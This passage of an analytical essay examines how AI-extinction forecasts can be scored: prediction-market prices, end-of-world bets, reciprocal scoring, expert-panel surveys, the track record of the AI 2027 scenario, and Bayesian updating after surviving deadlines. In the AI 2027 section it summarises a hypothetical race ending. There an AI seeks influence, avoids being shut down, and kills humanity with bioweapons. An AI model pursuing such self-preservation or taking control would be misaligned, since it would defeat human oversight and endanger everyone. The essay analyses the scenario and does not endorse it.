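For distant dates, Metaculus points hardly matter. A commenter under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a user will be alive then, and perhaps a 15% chance that the user will still care. Multiplied together, these come to about one in 11,000. Such a small chance gives users little reason to lower their forecasts towards zero, but also little reason to research them.

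### Money tied up for years

Prices can also be too high, because traders who sell extinction short have to wait for their money. Suppose a trader is certain that humanity will survive and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A NO share that pays $1 in three years is worth only 1 / 1.05³, or 86 cents, to that trader today. If YES costs 10 cents, NO costs 90, and the trader will leave the market alone despite thinking that YES is worthless. The longer the wait, the higher the price this trader will tolerate:

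| Years until the market pays | Value today of a certain $1 | Highest YES price the trader will leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86 cents | 14 cents |
| 10 | 61 cents | 39 cents |
| 23 | 33 cents | 67 cents |
| 73 | 3 cents | 97 cents |

On Manifold, a few worried people can raise the price of YES by spending a little mana to express alarm, and the price stays there if nobody trades against them. A price of 5% for extinction by 2030 could therefore come from traders who think the risk is 30% but don't want to hold YES, or from a market where most people think the risk is zero but would rather use their mana elsewhere.

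### Prices on Manifold and Metaculus

On Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 2% in late October 2025, with 142 forecasters. *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause. On Manifold, questions with nearer dates have attracted very few traders. Seven people had traded on *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, and eight on *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*.

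| Site | Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | AI kills over 5% of humanity within three months | 2030 | 5% | 2025 |
| Manifold | Rogue AI kills at least a million people | 2030 | 3% | Early 2026 |
| Manifold | The same | 2050 | 36% | Early 2026 |
| Manifold | The same | 2100 | 78% | Early 2026 |
| Metaculus | Humans are extinct | Five years after AGI | 2% | October 2025 |
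| Metaculus | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 2% | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | Population falls by at least 10% within five years, from any cause | 2100 | 33% | October 2025 |

All these readings are older than the warnings of September 2026, so the numbers may have moved since.

Some of these forecasts are hard to reconcile. Manifold traders thought an AI disaster that kills 400 million people by 2030 was more likely than one that kills a million. The million-death market counts only actions that the AI's operators did not expect, which could explain some of the difference, but with seven or eight traders the difference could easily be noise. Metaculus users thought extinction within five years of AGI was twice as likely as extinction from any cause by 2100. Both forecasts can be right only if there is a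 good chance that AGI arrives very late this century or never. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast*, another forum post, found a larger mismatch in older figures. Metaculus users then gave extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while their answers to a related series of questions implied a 12% chance that more than 95% of humanity would die.

The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck wrote in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that prices on extinction "trade more like opinion polls", because YES holders cannot win and NO holders can earn more elsewhere. A commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls". Because these prices weight people by how much play money they are willing to spend, they could be less representative than a survey that counts everyone once.

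Scrooge McDuck's solution was to open markets on smaller death tolls, which would leave most traders alive to collect their winnings. The prices in these markets are more meaningful, but the markets exclude the worst outcomes. A commenter on the 5% market pointed out that it effectively covers only disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people and leave Manifold working. A trader who expects AI to kill either nobody or everybody would sell YES in that market, however worried they were.

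In another Manifold market, traders bet on what probability experts in 2100 will think people should have given, in 2023, to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. The price was 38% in 2025, with 17 traders. This market can pay pessimists as well as optimists, because survivors might conclude that humanity had been lucky. But its creator plans to settle it by polling experts in 2100, and one trader asked what would happen if the creator had died by then.

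### Bets paid in advance

To avoid the problem of uncollectable winnings, the doubter can pay the believer now, and the believer can repay a larger sum later if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030, GMT (Caplan 2017).

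Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He would therefore win after a catastrophe that left 3,000 survivors, although it would have counted as extinction in the 2022 tournament. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if they build one and carelessly release it. The debts pass to the heirs of both men.

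Let *q* be the probability that Yudkowsky never has to repay because the world ends. Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even when the $100 equals the expected repayment:

100 = 200 × (1 − *q*), so *q* = 50%.

But Caplan could have invested the $100 for 13 years. If *r* is the yearly return after inflation, the break-even point is

*q* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

| Yearly return after inflation | Break-even probability of doom |
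|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, the $100 would have doubled anyway, so Caplan would gain nothing from the bet even if doom were impossible. He described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

The chance of default lowers the break-even point further. If Caplan could earn 2% elsewhere and thought Yudkowsky had only an 80% chance of repaying in a surviving world, he would break even at a 19% chance of extinction instead of 35%. One commenter thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both parties would remember and bother to settle. Another noted that Yudkowsky's credit risk might depend on his fear of AI. People who expect the world to end have less reason to save, so they may be least able to repay if they are wrong.

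The economist Scott Sumner asked how this differs from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 4% above inflation, he would owe about $167 in 2030 instead of $200. He would owe nothing on either if AI killed everyone, so the bank loan would be cheaper however likely that was. Such a bet is therefore financially better than a loan only for a believer who can't borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation, or who defaults on the bet.

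The bet is weak evidence of what either man believed. At a 2% return and with no risk of default, Caplan should have accepted whether he thought doom had a 30% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he was jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

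### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to cause extinction soon, has made two similar bets with shorter deadlines. For one of them, Vasco Grilo paid €10,000 in 2024 on Colbourn's behalf to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. According to Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. Grilo planned to pass the money to an animal charity.

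Interest rates matter less over such a short period. Grilo assumed a 5% yearly return, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 over 3.67 years. If repayment were certain, he would break even at a 40% chance of extinction. If he expected to receive only 90% of the money if humanity survived, he would break even at 33%. He estimated the chance of extinction at one in ten million a year.

Colbourn estimated about even odds of extinction by the start of 2028, but he could have gained from the bet at a much lower probability. He thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. If a euro now is worth at least 1.9 later ones to him, he breaks even at a probability of extinction of at most 1 − 1.9/2, or 5%. For someone who values early money this highly, accepting the bet is weak evidence of pessimism.

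Commenters objected that Colbourn should have borrowed the money instead. He replied that banks would not lend to him without a steady income, and that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was. Another commenter thought bets made for publicity give a misleading picture of what people believe.

Colbourn also offered to bet up to $250,000, but had trouble guaranteeing repayment. He had heard that a contract using his house as security might be unenforceable, and placing the money with a third party would have tied it up. Setting aside the whole repayment defeats the purpose of the bet, because it leaves the believer with less money to spend before the predicted extinction than if he had not bet. Without security, the doubter has to rely on the believer's honesty.

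In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a bet with Colbourn on the same terms as his earlier one with Yudkowsky. He paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Because his money would double in under four years, a return of 2% a year elsewhere lowers the break-even probability of extinction only from 50% to about 46%.

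Caplan added that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and that he had never met anyone who claimed to do so. Scrooge McDuck had already answered a similar argument, saying that massive borrowing is usually a bad idea even for people who expect doom soon. Someone who thinks extinction has a 50% chance also thinks they are as likely as not to survive and have to repay the debts, so modest borrowing is compatible with a high estimate of the risk.

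### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting to see whether the event happens. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organizer can pay as soon as everyone has answered. Karger and colleagues recommended this method for existential risk in their 2022 paper.

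Reciprocal scoring relies on forecasters expecting the other group to try to find the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, copy 100 million from a quick search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. If the prize requires only that they agree, all three strategies are stable, since anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. But if two of them know that the third will always build a serious model, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, their best strategy is to build one too.

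In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method by having 1,284 people predict things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy under the Brier score, another (the reciprocal group) could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group took part in a random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers also scored the forecasters' ranges of uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group, at −0.51 against −0.61, though it still beat the control group.

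This is good evidence that people make an effort when paid to predict superforecasters' answers, but weaker evidence that the method would work for scoring forecasts of extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were matching a panel they had reason to think more skilled than themselves. The superforecasters were also competing for ordinary accuracy prizes, which tied their answers to real outcomes. Two groups predicting each other's views on extinction could both score well even if both were wrong.

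Forecasters who want to match others have a reason to hide unusual views. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about both truth and matching, so their best answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from the others. Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction is 10%, expects the others to say 0.4%, and cares three times as much about matching as about truth. Their best answer is then (10% + 3 × 0.4%) / 4, or 2.8%. Forecasters in the model answer honestly only because they are assumed to expect the others, on average, to agree with them.

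Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold back private information, and suggest using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with missing facts, but much less with disagreements over how to interpret facts that everyone knows, such as whether rapid progress in AI means it will become uncontrollable.

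Besides using reciprocal scoring, the 2022 tournament rewarded forecasts of smaller events that could precede a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten doubts that bad incentives explain the tournament's low estimates of extinction, since most participants were probably giving their honest opinions and had little to gain from adjusting such small numbers. The gap that remained between the experts and the superforecasters supports this, because the two groups should have ended up closer together if the prizes had strongly rewarded a single consensus.

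### An error in the expert panel's first report

The LEAP result that the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected also came from a question about other people's answers. In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked the experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard described the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and the institute had corrected the wording by December 2.

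The same answer can reflect different beliefs. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and trusts the panel to judge it unanimously and correctly. The expected share of panelists who choose "rapid" is 23%. Another expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, but expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 16% if it isn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 86% + 0.9 × 16%, which is also 23%.

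Some respondents may not have calculated an average. Bouchard compared the question to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 49% likely might answer 0%, and someone who thinks it is 51% likely might answer 100%.

A coauthor of the report defended the question by saying that a later panel can settle it, which lets the institute reward accurate answers. People may reasonably disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a vote is a practical way to decide. The mistake still matters for unconditional estimates of catastrophe, because they require a probability of rapid progress, which the survey did not measure.

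Even rewarding forecasters for predicting how a future panel will vote would not help with extinction. Any panelists who can vote in 2030 will agree that humanity has survived, so the best prediction is that 0% of them will report extinction, whatever the risk.

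## Judging forecasters by predictions that come due earlier

People who forecast extinction usually forecast other things too, and many of those predictions have already come due. If the accurate forecasters disagreed with the inaccurate ones about extinction, that would be a reason to prefer the accurate forecasters' view. The two most useful track records come from the 2022 tournament and *AI 2027*.

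### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The resolved questions concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the outcomes with the predictions participants made between June and October 2022.

Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly at the 3rd percentile.

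However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

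These results are a reason to trust a group's median more than any one member's answer, but they don't make the simple rules useful for forecasting extinction. The no-change rule predicts survival every year, so it would be right in every year before an extinction and wrong only in the year it happened.

### Four surprises in AI

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

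| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiply the four quotients, we get a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts, which would be strong evidence if the four outcomes were independent. They aren't, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and someone who foresaw that improvement would have done well on every question. If the four amount to a single test, the ratio is only about 3.

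The experts may also tend to expect fast change in their own fields. In climate technology, they were more optimistic than the superforecasters and further from the truth. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

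Even if the superforecasters conceded that they had been wrong about AI progress, they might still disagree with the experts about extinction. In the tournament's follow-up survey, assuming AGI by 2070 narrowed the gap between the two groups' median forecasts for 2100 only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what advanced AI would do, which benchmark scores cannot settle.

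A better test of the forecasters' views on AI progress comes due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in favor of the experts if he does, but only 1.09 in favor of the superforecasters if he doesn't.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the 38 questions estimated long-run risks as higher or lower than the rest did. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

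The participants who best predicted events did not give noticeably lower estimates of extinction risk than the rest, although those who best predicted one another's answers did. If general forecasting skill led people to low estimates, the participants who best predicted events should have given lower ones too. This is a problem for anyone who trusts superforecasters on extinction because of their record on short-range questions.

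The null result cannot rule out a modest link. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. For the 29 AI experts who forecast extinction, the figure is about 0.37.

Luck in the accuracy scores makes a link between skill and beliefs about extinction even harder to see. Nearly every sensible forecaster scores well on a question about an unlikely event that did not happen, so the ranking depends heavily on a few surprises. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is hard to tell from zero even with all 169 participants.

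The questions also covered very different subjects. A participant who foresaw the Olympiad gold medal but expected cheap hydrogen could get a mediocre score, even though only the first prediction has much to do with AI. The result is therefore about forecasting skill in general. The institute would need many more resolved questions about AI to find out whether people who understand AI better give higher or lower estimates of the risk, preferably questions whose outcomes don't all depend on the same trend.

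### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on April 3, 2025, allows a more detailed check because it contains many dated predictions. In the race ending, AI systems match the best human programmers in March 2027 and surpass human AI researchers in August. By December they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and colleagues set the human deaths in mid-2030, two and a half years after superintelligence arrives in their story. AI systems cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until the remaining people get in the way. The AI then releases "a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities". Most people die within hours after a chemical triggers the weapons, and drones kill the few survivors. Anyone who treats the story as a forecast should therefore wait until 2030 to check its ending.

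Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. Scott Alexander, a coauthor, suggested in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten that readers think of their scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". By that description, about four-fifths of the futures the team considered would move more slowly.

Some reporters left out this uncertainty. In July 2025 a column in the Iowa paper Cityview (2025) said that AI will "outthink us, then kill us", and attributed the prediction to the scenario. When the team published later dates for automated coding that winter, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek ran a similar headline, *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026),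 although the article correctly notes that the update does not try to predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity. TechCentral.ie gave the scenario's date for the end of humanity as "the mid-2030s", about five years later than the scenario's actual date of mid-2030.

Several newspapers also got the size of the supposed delay wrong. They compared the team's old modal year with a new estimate that was not a mode, and some presented the output of a model set up with Eli Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. According to the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded, his median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. This substantial delay was in his forecast for AGI rather than for extinction.

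### Grading the milestones

AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions. For each one it could measure, it estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the story in *AI 2027*. If a change that takes six months in the story took a year, the pace was 50%. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

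The biggest early miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The team expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation about four months late. The story's leading AI company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team thought the real lead was two months at most.

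Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose an average that flatters them, but this team chose one of the less flattering options. It averaged over categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase may come from dropping older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. They also reported clear misses. In the scenario, China's leaders pull the country's AI research together in mid-2026 and direct most new chips to it, but this seems not to have happened. The leading company in the scenario also has better security by then than Anthropic or OpenAI had achieved.

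A pace of 65% to 90% is a good result for such a detailed story, but much of that success came from following trends. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they relied heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" for 2025 and 2026. Trend extrapolation also did better than individual forecasters in the tournament. Other forecasters made similar mistakes about AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey designed partly to track an "AI 2027 worldview". Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

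In a scenario published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. He also predicted that models would improve by reasoning step by step and by using more computing power to answer each question. These predictions are harder to explain as trend-following, although the team says the scenario also got many things wrong.

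### Dates that moved back and forth

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, by the project's rough reconstruction. It fell to 2027 by the end of 2022. Since *AI 2027* came out, the team has moved its dates later and then earlier again:

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 |
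| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote that coding agents had improved faster over the winter than the three had expected. That April they also moved their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half closer.

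The November revision followed a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

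The press also reported this return to earlier dates. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year".

Other observers are less convinced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli also distrusts informal staff polls in which Anthropic researchers reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Answers to an OpenAI survey imply a factor of only about 1.3.

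Since August the team's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts left this unclear, so part of the shift towards earlier dates may come from the new assumption.

A good forecaster may revise a date many times. Someone who follows the evidence can't know in advance whether the next revision will be earlier or later, so dates that only ever moved later would suggest a bias. This team's dates have moved both ways. But the changes show how uncertain any single predicted year is. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, a range of 43 years.

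### From progress to extinction

Kokotajlo and colleagues have been roughly right about AI progress so far, and it is tempting to conclude that they are probably right about the danger too. Their argument for danger needs several more steps, and the checked predictions mostly concern the first:

| Step towards extinction | What the checked predictions show |
|---|---|
| AI becomes able to automate AI research | Close to the scenario's pace, and recently ahead on one measure |
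| Automated research soon leads to superintelligence | Nothing yet |
| The superintelligence has goals that nobody intended | Very little, because the models so far are much weaker |
| Companies and governments fail to stop it | Some wrong predictions about China and security |
| The superintelligence is able to kill everyone, and does | Nothing yet |

On the second step, Tadepalli points out that METR's report is only about AI speeding up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that this research will become automated, but doubt that the resulting systems would quickly master other kinds of work, where data may be slow to collect. Kokotajlo and colleagues also warned that their forecast was much less grounded after 2026, so the predictions that people can check today are the ones in which the team was most confident.

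The third step, about the AI's goals, is even more speculative. In the scenario, the AI's main goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the team had given these specific goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Many other goals could be just as dangerous, so this is not the team's probability that AI will turn against people. But accurate predictions of benchmark scores and revenue cannot show which goals a future system will have.

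*AI 2027* shows the limits of the inference in the fourth step. Its race and slowdown endings share the same story until late 2027, so even if every prediction up to that point came true, that would be no reason to think the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputes the last step. He argues that a world with such powerful technology would have far better defenses against engineered diseases, and that people would have capable AI on their side. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so people have no trustworthy AI to defend them. The dispute about biological defense therefore depends partly on the third step. Faster progress would strengthen both the attacker and any defenders who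 can trust their AI, so it could help either side.

Being right about the first step should still raise the probability of extinction, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Let *F* stand for fast AI progress and *E* for extinction by some date, and suppose that *E* cannot happen without *F*. Then

P(*E* | *F*) = P(*E*) / P(*F*).

Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance, and thought it could happen only if progress was fast, should raise that estimate on learning that progress is certain to be fast. The new estimate should be 4% if they had given fast progress a 25% chance, but only 1.25% if they had given it an 80% chance. Skeptics who doubted the danger because they expected slow progress should therefore change their minds most. Those who expected fast progress and doubted the danger for other reasons have learned little.

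Good predictions could also raise the probability indirectly, by showing that a forecaster has good judgment. If Kokotajlo understands AI unusually well, outsiders might reasonably defer to him about its goals too. How much they should defer depends on whether his near-term and extinction forecasts draw on the same understanding. Someone who foresaw step-by-step reasoning in 2021 probably knows something about how developers train these systems, which is more relevant to what goals the systems might acquire than to how governments will react or whether a disease could reach everyone. The tournament is the closest thing to a direct test of whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to extinction, and there was no sign that its more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower probabilities of extinction than the others.

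Recent forecasts suggest that people can come to expect much more AI progress without becoming pessimistic about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how important LEAP's forecasters, asked in April and May 2026, expected AI to be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of a technology's impact. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030. Yet 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

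The same reasoning applies to mistaken predictions. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was a good reason to lower the probability of extinction by 2030, since the AI systems that might cause it would probably arrive later. It was a much weaker reason to think that those systems would be safe once they arrived. To learn about that, forecasters would have to choose predictions about the later steps, such as whether more capable models become harder to control, before knowing the results.

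## How far survival past a deadline should change long-run estimates

When a deadline passes and people are still alive, forecasters should lower their probability of extinction by 2100. The size of the reduction depends on how much of that probability they had placed before the deadline. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence, but if they may, the calculation is simple.

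### The survival formula

Let *T* be the probability of extinction by 2100 and *E* the part of it that falls before the deadline. Suppose *T* is 20% and *E* is 1%, and imagine 1,000 possible futures. Humanity goes extinct by 2100 in 200 of them, and in 10 of those 200 it does so before the deadline. People who are alive after the deadline know that they are not in one of the 10. That leaves 990 futures, 190 of which end in extinction by 2100, so the probability is now 190/990, or 19.2%. In general,

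*T* after survival = (*T* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

The fall is *E*(1 − *T*) / (1 − *E*), which can't be negative, so survival alone never raises the probability of extinction by 2100. With *T* at 20%, the fall can be tiny or almost total:

| Risk before the deadline (*E*) | *T* after survival | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 15.8% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 8.9 |
| 15% | 5.9% | 14.1 |
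| 20% | 0% | 20 |

The same result is easier to remember in odds. If humanity will last until 2100, it is certain to survive the deadline. If it will die out by 2100, its probability of surviving the deadline is 1 − *E*/*T*. Survival therefore multiplies the odds of extinction by 1 − *E*/*T*, so the strength of the evidence depends only on the share of the long-run risk that came before the deadline. A forecaster who put three-quarters of a 20% risk before the deadline has to cut the odds from 1:4 to 1:16.

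Here is what the formula does to some of the survey medians:

| Forecast | Deadline | *E* | *T* | *T* after the deadline passes safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022: extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 3% | 2.98% |
| AI experts, 2022: extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 3% | 1.9% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| LEAP experts, 2026: over 10% of humanity dies, if AI progress is rapid | 2030 | 1% | 10% | 9.1% |

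These results are rough because they compare medians, but an AI expert who gave the median answers in 2022 will barely need to revise their long-run estimate when 2030 ends.

Evan Hubinger put the probability of extinction by September 2036 at over 10% but gave no estimate for 2100. Suppose his 2036 estimate is exactly 10%. Survival past that date should then lower his estimate for 2100 to 2.2% if it would have been 12%, but only to 55.6% if it would have been 60%. Anyone who plans to hold him to account in 2036 should ask him now for his 2100 estimate.

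The formula assumes a fixed end date. Someone who estimates the risk over "the next 75 years" in 2026 and again in 2036 has replaced the ten years that passed with ten later ones, which may be riskier. The formula also accounts only for survival. By 2036 people will have learned a great deal about AI, and some of it may be alarming. A forecaster could reasonably give a higher estimate of extinction by 2100 than ten years earlier, but survival could not be the reason for the increase.

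Forecasters can also change *E* without changing *T* much. When the AI Futures Project pushed back its dates for automated coding last winter, eWeek reported that the team thought the most dramatic risks might come later but had not vanished. Those positions are consistent if the danger depends on very capable AI and such AI is only delayed. If the danger comes later, less of the risk falls before any given deadline, so survival past that deadline is weaker evidence.

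### Danger that has passed and views that have lost weight

Most people are unsure which account of AI is right, and survival can change how much they trust each account. Take someone who divides their belief among three views:

| View | Weight now | Extinction by 2036 | Extinction by 2100 | Weight after survival to 2036 | Risk from then until 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early danger | 0.2 | 50% | 60% | 0.11 | 20% |
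| Late danger | 0.4 | 2% | 40% | 0.44 | 39% |
| Near safety | 0.4 | 0% | 1% | 0.45 | 1% |

The weighted average probability of extinction is 10.8% by 2036 and 28.4% by 2100. Survival to 2036 lowers the 2100 figure to (28.4 − 10.8) / (100 − 10.8), or about 19.7%. Each view's new weight is its old weight times the probability of survival to 2036 on that view, divided by 0.892, the overall probability of survival.

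Almost all of the 8.7-point fall comes from removing the risk from years that have already passed. If the person keeps the old weights and only removes the risk before 2036 from each view, the total is 0.2 × 20% + 0.4 × 38.8% + 0.4 × 1%, or 19.9%. Changing the weights lowers the total by only another 0.2 points.

Shifting belief from the early-danger view to the other two makes hardly any difference to the estimate, even though that view has lost nearly half its weight. Once 2036 has passed, the remaining risk on the early-danger view is only 20%, which happens to be about the average of the other two.

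The split between learning and passed danger depends on the order of the steps. If the person changes the weights first, while extinction by 2100 still has a 60% chance on the early-danger view, learning accounts for 3.7 points and passed danger for 5.0. Removing the passed danger first seems better for someone making decisions in 2036, who cares only about the risk still ahead.

Learning matters more when the early-danger view implies a very different risk for the rest of the century. Below, extinction by 2036 still has a 50% chance on that view, but its figure for 2100 varies:

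| Early-danger figure for 2100 | Total before 2036 | After crossing out past danger | After also changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26.6% | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| 60% | 28.4% | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 31.9% | 26.5% |

In the first row, learning raises the estimate. On that version of the early-danger view, humanity is nearly safe once it gets past 2036, so evidence against the view increases the estimated risk for the decades that follow. The total still ends up well below where it began, as the formula requires.

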